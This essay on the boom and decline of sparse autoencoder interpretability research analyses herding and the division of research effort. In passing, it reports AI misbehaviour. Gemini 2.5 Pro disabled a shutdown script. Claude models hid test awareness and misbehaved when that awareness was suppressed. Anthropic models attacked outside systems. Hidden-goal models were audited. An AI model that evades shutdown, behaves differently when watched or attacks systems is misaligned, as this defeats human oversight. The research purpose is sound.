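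SAEs have also helped with audits. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it, which SAEs helped them do. However, the auditors had access to the model's training data, which included a small proportion of obviously suspicious documents. DeepMind's team admired the study but thought that some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search and might not work on a real case.

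SAEs also had positive results on two narrower tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, and found no competing method that did this better without doing more damage elsewhere. Smith and colleagues considered the task rather contrived, because the concept is simple and easy for an SAE to capture. In another study, SAEs were better than the alternatives at classifying personal information, but worse when the data was only in English.

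Circuit tracing is probably the most important method developed from SAEs. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but has latents that read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones. Researchers replace the model's neurons with these latents, then calculate how much each latent contributes to later ones on a particular prompt. For example, if a latent has a value of 2 and each unit raises a later latent by 0.5, it contributes 1. Doing this for every pair of latents gives an enormous graph, which researchers cut down to its strongest links and interpret by hand.

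By tracing circuits, Anthropic found that a model can plan ahead while it writes. But the method was hard to apply to long texts, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that it would have to improve both the method and how it interpreted the results before it could follow the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning. A commenter on DeepMind's negative results liked that the researchers accepted that the method's components weren't the model's true units and might need adjusting by hand. Tracing circuits is a more modest use of dictionary learning than listing everything a model represents.

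### DeepMind after March 2025

After these negative results, Smith and colleagues turned to studying models built to be deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models change during training.

By December 2025, the team was calling its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers start with a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

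Google DeepMind took its main example from Anthropic. In pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Their best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it. DeepMind's researchers wrote that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this sort of steering easier.

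DeepMind's team recognised that the direction might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. The team thought this unlikely. Even if it were true, this would not affect the comparison much, since SAE directions could have the same problem.

In some cases, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutting down took priority over its other task, it always complied.

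On 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing its new approach, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2. The release did not contradict that approach, because the team had never given up SAEs as a tool for discovery. But it once again let outsiders do SAE projects with few resources, while the team was saying that it was much easier to make a large contribution by studying reasoning models.

### Anthropic after circuit tracing

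Anthropic stayed closer to the original idea for longer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Like an SAE, the system needs no labels, but a reader doesn't have to work out what each latent means.

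Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked them by other methods. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents equipped with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. This was a stronger test than the earlier audit, where the training data may have revealed the answer. One of the lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni, had previously led the study that found SAE probes rarely outperformed other methods.

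Other recent work at Anthropic does not use a dictionary. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce, by averaging the effects of small changes over many texts. Anthropic published an improved version in October 2026. That project drew on people and tools from the SAE boom. Kola Ayonrinde, who led it, had written an SAE paper as a MATS scholar in 2024, and Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration.

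In research from Anthropic's Fellows Program in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap returned to individual neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. Without training a dictionary, they chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

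Goodfire made a similar case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse and predictable and that people can describe them briefly. In one large model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons tested in each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in other models, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. These shares are much larger than in Goodfire's example, so it's too early to say that neurons generally make SAEs unnecessary.

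Anthropic's main interpretability team changed its priorities more explicitly in December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while tools that turn activations into text were improving. Anthropic was already building monitors on such tools, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

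Changes in AI models also contributed to this decision. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of that reasoning. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents, including some in which its models had attacked outside computer systems. Lindsey gives these as reasons for wanting quicker results, and they would apply even if SAEs had worked better.

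### What do the results say about the choice made in 2024?

The results are better evidence about how researchers worked on SAEs than about whether they should have started. AxBench and DeepMind's test on harmful requests compared SAEs with simple methods that already existed. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled that a MATS project in 2023 had found that difference in means worked very well for both steering and classification. That result became one figure in a paper on representation engineering. SAEs were too new for the project to include them, but somebody could have made the comparison soon afterwards. Instead, AxBench came out eight months after Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, and DeepMind's test came out ten months after them.

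People who worked on SAEs would not necessarily have done better to work on these simpler methods. A difference in means takes one subtraction, and dozens more researchers would probably not have improved it much. The more serious loss may be progress on ambitious alternatives such as weight decomposition, but experiments on SAEs can't show what those would have achieved with more people in 2024.

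Researchers in 2024 also could not have run all of today's tests of SAEs. Google DeepMind notes that before 2025 models had shown only minor signs of recognising when they were being tested, so nobody could have checked whether SAEs helped suppress that behaviour in a real model. Better models created new uses for interpretability, and some of these happened to favour simple steering and probing.

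The critics also relied on part of this work. AxBench, DeepMind's test and Jørgensen and Hansen's reply all used Gemma Scope, and without a large, free set of SAEs it would have been much harder to compare SAEs with other methods. But Gemma Scope was one laboratory's project, and the field could probably have learned whether SAEs were useful with far fewer people designing new ones at the same time.

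## Was it herding or a reasonable bet?

It was probably some of both. Laboratories had good reasons to bet on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in late 2023, when two groups had already published promising results. Many of those who followed in 2024 seem to have relied more on the judgement of laboratories and mentors than on their own tests. At least some of the later growth therefore fits the definition of herding, which is choosing an approach because others chose it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. But copying a well-informed group can be reasonable for each researcher and still leave the field's effort badly divided.

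### Four reasons to join a crowd

Researchers may crowd onto a method because each of them has seen good evidence for it. They may instead infer that it must be good from the fact that others chose it, which economists call an information cascade. The crowd can also make a method more productive, by building tools and producing results that newcomers can compare with their own. Finally, the method may lead to jobs, papers or a place with an influential mentor. These explanations make different predictions:

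| Explanation | Who takes the method up | What makes people leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good evidence | People who have checked the results, including groups with no contact | Bad results, whoever publishes them |
| Information cascade | People who have seen respected groups choose it and have run few tests themselves | A little contrary news, or a leader's change of mind |
| Shared tools | More people as the tools improve | A rival with equally good tools (doubts alone have little effect) |
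| Careers and mentors | People whose mentor or hoped-for employer favours it | A change in what the mentor or employer wants |

Only the cascade is clearly herding. Someone who picks SAEs because the software is good has a sound reason to expect a productive project, and someone who picks them to get a job may have no opinion about whether they work. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) draws similar distinctions and notes that these explanations are compatible. A student could easily have had all four reasons.

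### How a cascade goes wrong

Banerjee's examples of people influenced by what others are doing include academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". He explains the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of 100 people also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, which leaves only the initial 51% chance, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

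*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a model of herding that is easy to calculate. Suppose a research method is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. The researchers decide one after another whether to adopt the method. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

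If the method is in fact good, the first two decisions go as follows:

- The first researcher follows the private signal, adopting with probability 0.6 and rejecting with probability 0.4.
- After an adoption, the second researcher adopts on a good signal (0.6) and on half of the bad ones (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), which makes 0.8. The probability that both adopt is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- After a rejection, the second researcher rejects on a bad signal (0.4) and on half of the good ones (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), which makes 0.7. The probability that both reject is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
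- In the remaining 0.24 of cases they disagree. Their decisions cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

Two adoptions are enough to start a cascade. The first two researchers both adopt with probability 0.48 if the method is good and 0.28 if it is bad. A third researcher with a bad signal multiplies these by 0.4 and 0.6, the chances of getting that signal in each case, which gives 0.192 and 0.168. The method is still more likely to be good than bad, by 53% to 47%, so the third researcher adopts it despite the signal. Because the third would have adopted with either signal, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and also adopts, as does everyone after. Two rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way.

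Whenever a pair disagrees, the process starts again with the same odds, so the share of cascades that settle on the wrong choice is 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.37. A cascade almost always begins within the first ten people, since the probability that none has begun by then is 0.24⁵, or less than 0.1%.

A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so copying is slightly better for the individual. But the field does much worse than it could. If 50 researchers pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

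A cascade is also fragile. Two adoptions make it 63% likely that the method is good (0.48/0.76), and the probability is still 63% after a thousand more people follow. One unfavourable public result, as reliable as a private signal, lowers it to 53%. The next researcher whose own signal is bad will then reject the method. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that comes from sanctions or from the benefits of doing what others do, which becomes more robust as more people join.

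It also matters who decides first. If the first researcher's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time, then everyone else copies the first, and they are all wrong together 39% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders and expect novices to imitate an experienced person who acts first. Anthropic was well placed to be a fashion leader in October 2023 because it had the largest team in the field and an early result.

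However, researchers in 2024 could read one another's papers as well as see what others had chosen to work on. In the model, if people can see each other's signals, enough contrary evidence eventually corrects a mistake. How closely the field resembled a cascade therefore depends on how informative the papers were. They gave a lot of evidence that latents looked meaningful, but little about whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE with, which left it "pretty unclear how well they work". With so little evidence about usefulness, investment in SAEs by three leading laboratories was a relatively strong signal.

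### How should a field divide its effort?

Even if researchers all have the same good evidence, it may not be best for all of them to use the most promising method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance of finding it than guessing at the structure and building models of it. Because the chemists are rational, they all use crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure.

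They fail because each extra person helps less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method with n people working on it has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as n grows.

Suppose a field has 50 researchers and two methods, whose chances of success are 0.6(1 − e^(−n/10)) and 0.3(1 − e^(−n/10)) when n people work on them. These numbers are only for illustration. If everyone works on the better method, the expected number of successes is 0.60. The fiftieth person adds 0.0004 to this, but would add 0.029, about 67 times as much, by being the first to work on the other method.

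The best number of people for the better method, out of N, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (5 + 0.69) / 0.2 ≈ 28

With 28 people on one method and 22 on the other, the expected number of successes is 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so 0.83 is also the probability that the field solves its problem.

The benefit of splitting up depends heavily on the assumptions:

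| Assumption | All 50 on the better method | Best split | Result of best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.60 | 28/22 | 0.83 |
| The methods succeed independently, and one success is enough | 0.60 | 31/19 | 0.68 |
| The weaker method's p is 0.03 instead of 0.3 | 0.60 | 40/10 | 0.61 |
| Half of the work on each method also helps the other | 0.87 | 32/18 | 0.88 |
| A method needs all 50 people to reach its full chance | 0.60 | 50/0 | 0.60 |

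(The second row gives the probability of at least one success.)

If one method is much more likely to work, splitting researchers between the two gains almost nothing, although the formula still assigns ten people to the weaker one. Under the formula, the weaker method gets nobody only if its p is below about 0.004.

In the fourth row, tools built for one method also help the other, so concentrating on one loses very little. This happened to some extent with SAEs, since people working on weight decomposition later used an SAE technique. In the last row, each method needs its own tools, which take many people to build. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped curve, which here is p(3(n/50)² − 2(n/50)³). The first few people achieve little, and progress speeds up once there are enough of them. A 28/22 split would then give only 0.48 expected successes, because neither method would have enough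 people.

The measured share of SAE work doesn't look excessive by this standard. With seven alternatives, each as promising as the weaker method in the first row, about 12 of the 50 researchers (25%) should work on the best one. The best count of papers from autumn 2024 put SAEs at 18% to 26%. That match means little, because the probabilities are invented. But the example does show that a quarter of the field may be enough even for a method twice as promising as any other. SAEs took up a much larger share of Neel Nanda's stream in the MATS training programme and of DeepMind's interpretability team. That concentration is less worrying if other groups work on other things, but these two groups were closely linked through Nanda.

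### Do career incentives spread people out?

Kitcher argues that ambition can help a field avoid crowding. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. If all 50 researchers use the better method, each has a 1.2% chance of the prize, while someone who switched to the other method would have a 2.9% chance. Once 36 are using the better method and 14 the other, nobody gains by switching. That gives 0.81 expected successes, nearly as many as the best split. In this model, selfish researchers do better for the field than high-minded ones who all pursue whichever method looks best.

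*Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) argues that this result depends on everyone sharing one set of standards for which problems matter and what counts as a solution. When there are several sets of standards, researchers have to learn a group's techniques and get to know its people before they can contribute, and a result is worth more in a larger group. The paper compares this to operating systems, where developers write software for the one most people already have, even if a new one is excellent.

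This can reverse Kitcher's result. If the prize grows in proportion to the number of people on a method, the larger prize exactly offsets the extra competition. At a 28/22 split, the better method then offers 0.56 and the other 0.27, so everyone moves to the better one.

SAE research in 2024 looks more like this second case. A new SAE design had a ready audience, standard measures and earlier designs to compare it with. Someone with a completely different way of finding features had to persuade people that the problem was worth solving as well as solve it. Different work could still be rewarded, and the MATS project on refusal received more citations than that summer's SAE papers combined. But a new researcher would have found this hard to predict.

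Kitcher also shows how influential mentors, who can concentrate a field on one method, can help it change direction. If an alternative needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who switches to it may achieve nothing, but a laboratory head who brings several students can supply that critical mass. Lee Sharkey's team at Apollo Research did something like this when it turned from SAEs to weight decomposition.

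### Would less communication have helped?

In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how communication affects this kind of choice. Each researcher in his models tests whichever of two options currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of their contacts. A run of bad luck can make the better option look worse. If everyone sees those results at once, they may all give up on that option and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right, because some people kept testing the unpopular option. Having stubborn researchers in the group had a similar effect.

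Zollman's result may not apply to mechanistic interpretability, even though it is a small field whose members share results quickly on forums. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran his simulations with a much wider range of settings, including groups of four to 100 people. Fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the options were almost equally good. Zollman had used success rates that differed by 0.001. When the better option was easier to identify, less communication only slowed everyone down.

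The field was small in 2024, but in DeepMind's test on harmful requests, the difference between SAEs and ordinary probes was easy to see once somebody looked for it. Researchers had made too few such comparisons, and working more separately would not have led them to make more.

### What the start of the boom suggests

The timing of the first papers and the reasons people gave are more useful for distinguishing the four explanations than some of the best-known facts about the boom. All four predict rapid growth after the first successes. All four are also compatible with the disappointing results of 2025, because a bet on good evidence can fail. Good results wouldn't have ruled out a cascade either, since a cascade can settle on the right answer.

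The 2023 papers fit the good-evidence explanation, because two separate groups found latents that seemed easier to interpret than neurons. But both groups were responding to Anthropic's earlier work on superposition. If that work had exaggerated how much superposition occurs in real models, it would have misled both groups in the same way. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had started from different ideas.

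Later comments sound more like a cascade. One outsider was reassured that so many talented people were working on SAEs, because they were unlikely to all be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of American primary elections that describes the same reasoning, in which a candidate supported by 25,000 solid New Hampshire voters is probably not a bad choice. This inference is fair if the voters decided independently, but the size of the crowd adds very little evidence if most of them copied the first few.

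Even so, not everyone who joined the crowd was just copying. Daniel Tan, for example, ran his own experiments and left partly because of what he found. Scholars in the Summer 2024 MATS cohort also produced evidence, though much of it was about how to improve SAEs rather than whether to use them. In a textbook cascade, people have private evidence that their choices don't reveal, whereas here the most important evidence mostly didn't exist yet.

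Shared tools came too late to start the boom, but they help to explain why SAE projects continued to be attractive afterwards.

### How much was due to Neel Nanda?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the most direct claim about what caused the boom. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he attributes "a lot of" SAEs' rapid rise in popularity to Nanda's charisma and the large number of excitable young people he was mentoring.

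Garriga-Alonso was in a good position to notice this because he mentored MATS scholars at the same time as Nanda. But he says he didn't follow the excitement at its height, and he gives no figures for Nanda's influence. The MATS records lend his claim some support, since Nanda's stream was unusually large and mostly produced SAE papers.

But having many students explains how widely a mentor's choice of topic spreads, not why the mentor chose it. Nanda was teaching large groups before he turned to SAEs. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, whose listed topics are superposition and small models, has a section on how he mentored nine people at once through MATS. If charisma and student numbers were enough, those students would have started a boom in whatever they were working on. The SAE results were the obvious new factor in late 2023.

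Nanda's influence also can't explain Anthropic's decision to scale up SAEs or OpenAI's project, and he isn't an author of most of the SAE papers in the shallow review's list. He probably made the boom larger, especially among newcomers, but there would likely have been one without him.

Nanda's influence doesn't clearly favour the career explanation over the cascade, either. Students might have chosen SAEs because he controlled places in his stream, or because they thought he knew more than they did. Someone with little experience has good reason to defer to an expert, and an outside observer would see the same choice in either case. If a student with a secure job took up SAEs on his advice, that would be evidence for deference, but no published record shows how common this was.

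### Betting on a transformation

DeepMind's team defended the investment differently, as "most justified" by the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

This is a coherent reason for a risky bet. Suppose complete success would be worth 100, anything less would be worth 5, and the best alternative would reliably be worth 10. With a 10% chance of complete success, SAEs are worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which makes them the better choice even though they will probably disappoint. If the chance falls to 3%, they are worth 7.85, and it makes sense to switch. A team could therefore have been right both to invest in SAEs in 2024 and to cut back a year later.

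The hope of a transformation also affects how concentrated the field should have been. If better SAEs would have helped with every other kind of interpretability, the field was in something like the fourth row of the table above, where putting everyone on one method loses almost none of the expected successes. If SAEs were just one useful tool among several, it was closer to the first row, where doing so loses more than a quarter of them. As the hope faded, the same division of researchers became harder to defend.

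But this justification came afterwards, from people who had made the bet themselves. It also doesn't excuse the delay in testing. When the team tested SAEs on a practical task, it reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. The team could have made that argument a year earlier, and the larger the transformation it hoped for, the sooner some sign of it should have appeared. In the team's defence, Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental flaws from those that more work could fix. An early failure might have led people to improve SAEs instead of doing something else.

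### How quickly did people leave?

A cascade should collapse after a little bad news, and the change of mood in early 2025 can look like such a collapse. Garriga-Alonso thought DeepMind's announcement in March was the turning point. But AxBench had come out about two months earlier, and Christopher Potts complained that such results had little effect until influential insiders expressed doubts. If people were responding only to evidence, its source shouldn't have mattered so much.

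A reasonable reply is that Potts works on competing methods, while DeepMind's team had spent more than a year on SAEs and presumably wanted them to succeed. A negative result from a supporter is often more convincing than one from a rival. Evidence also adds up, so the third or fourth failure can change someone's mind even if it is no more informative than the first.

The leaders changed their minds gradually. Nanda's talk at the end of 2024 was billed as covering the biggest problems with SAEs. In February 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (Nanda, 2025), he told applicants that he had mostly wanted SAE projects in previous rounds but was now less excited about them. *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda, 2025), a conversation dated 27 March, already discussed "waning enthusiasm" for SAEs. Smith and colleagues called their own probing results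 "not enough to pivot on their own". This looks much more like people weighing evidence than a cascade breaking. The people who gave up on SAEs because DeepMind had are a better example of herding, and they may have taken up SAEs by following others too.

A quick exit doesn't prove there was a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where 60% of corn growers had adopted a hybrid seed by 1947, two years after it arrived, because it yielded three times as much as the old one. Two years later only 3% were using it. They present this as a possible reversed cascade, but the villagers dropped the seed because they thought the corn tasted worse, which they could only learn by growing and eating it. Some SAE researchers likewise left after trying the technique on problems they cared about.

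It isn't clear that most people left quickly. Dozens of people still seem to have been working on SAEs in 2025, and DeepMind released a second large set of them that December. The shared-tools explanation predicts this, since existing dictionaries and software were still useful to people who doubted the method. Publication delay could also explain part of it, because a paper that appeared in the summer of 2025 may have come from a project that began in 2024. Knowing when people started and dropped SAE projects would help settle this, as would asking them what they had tested before they began.
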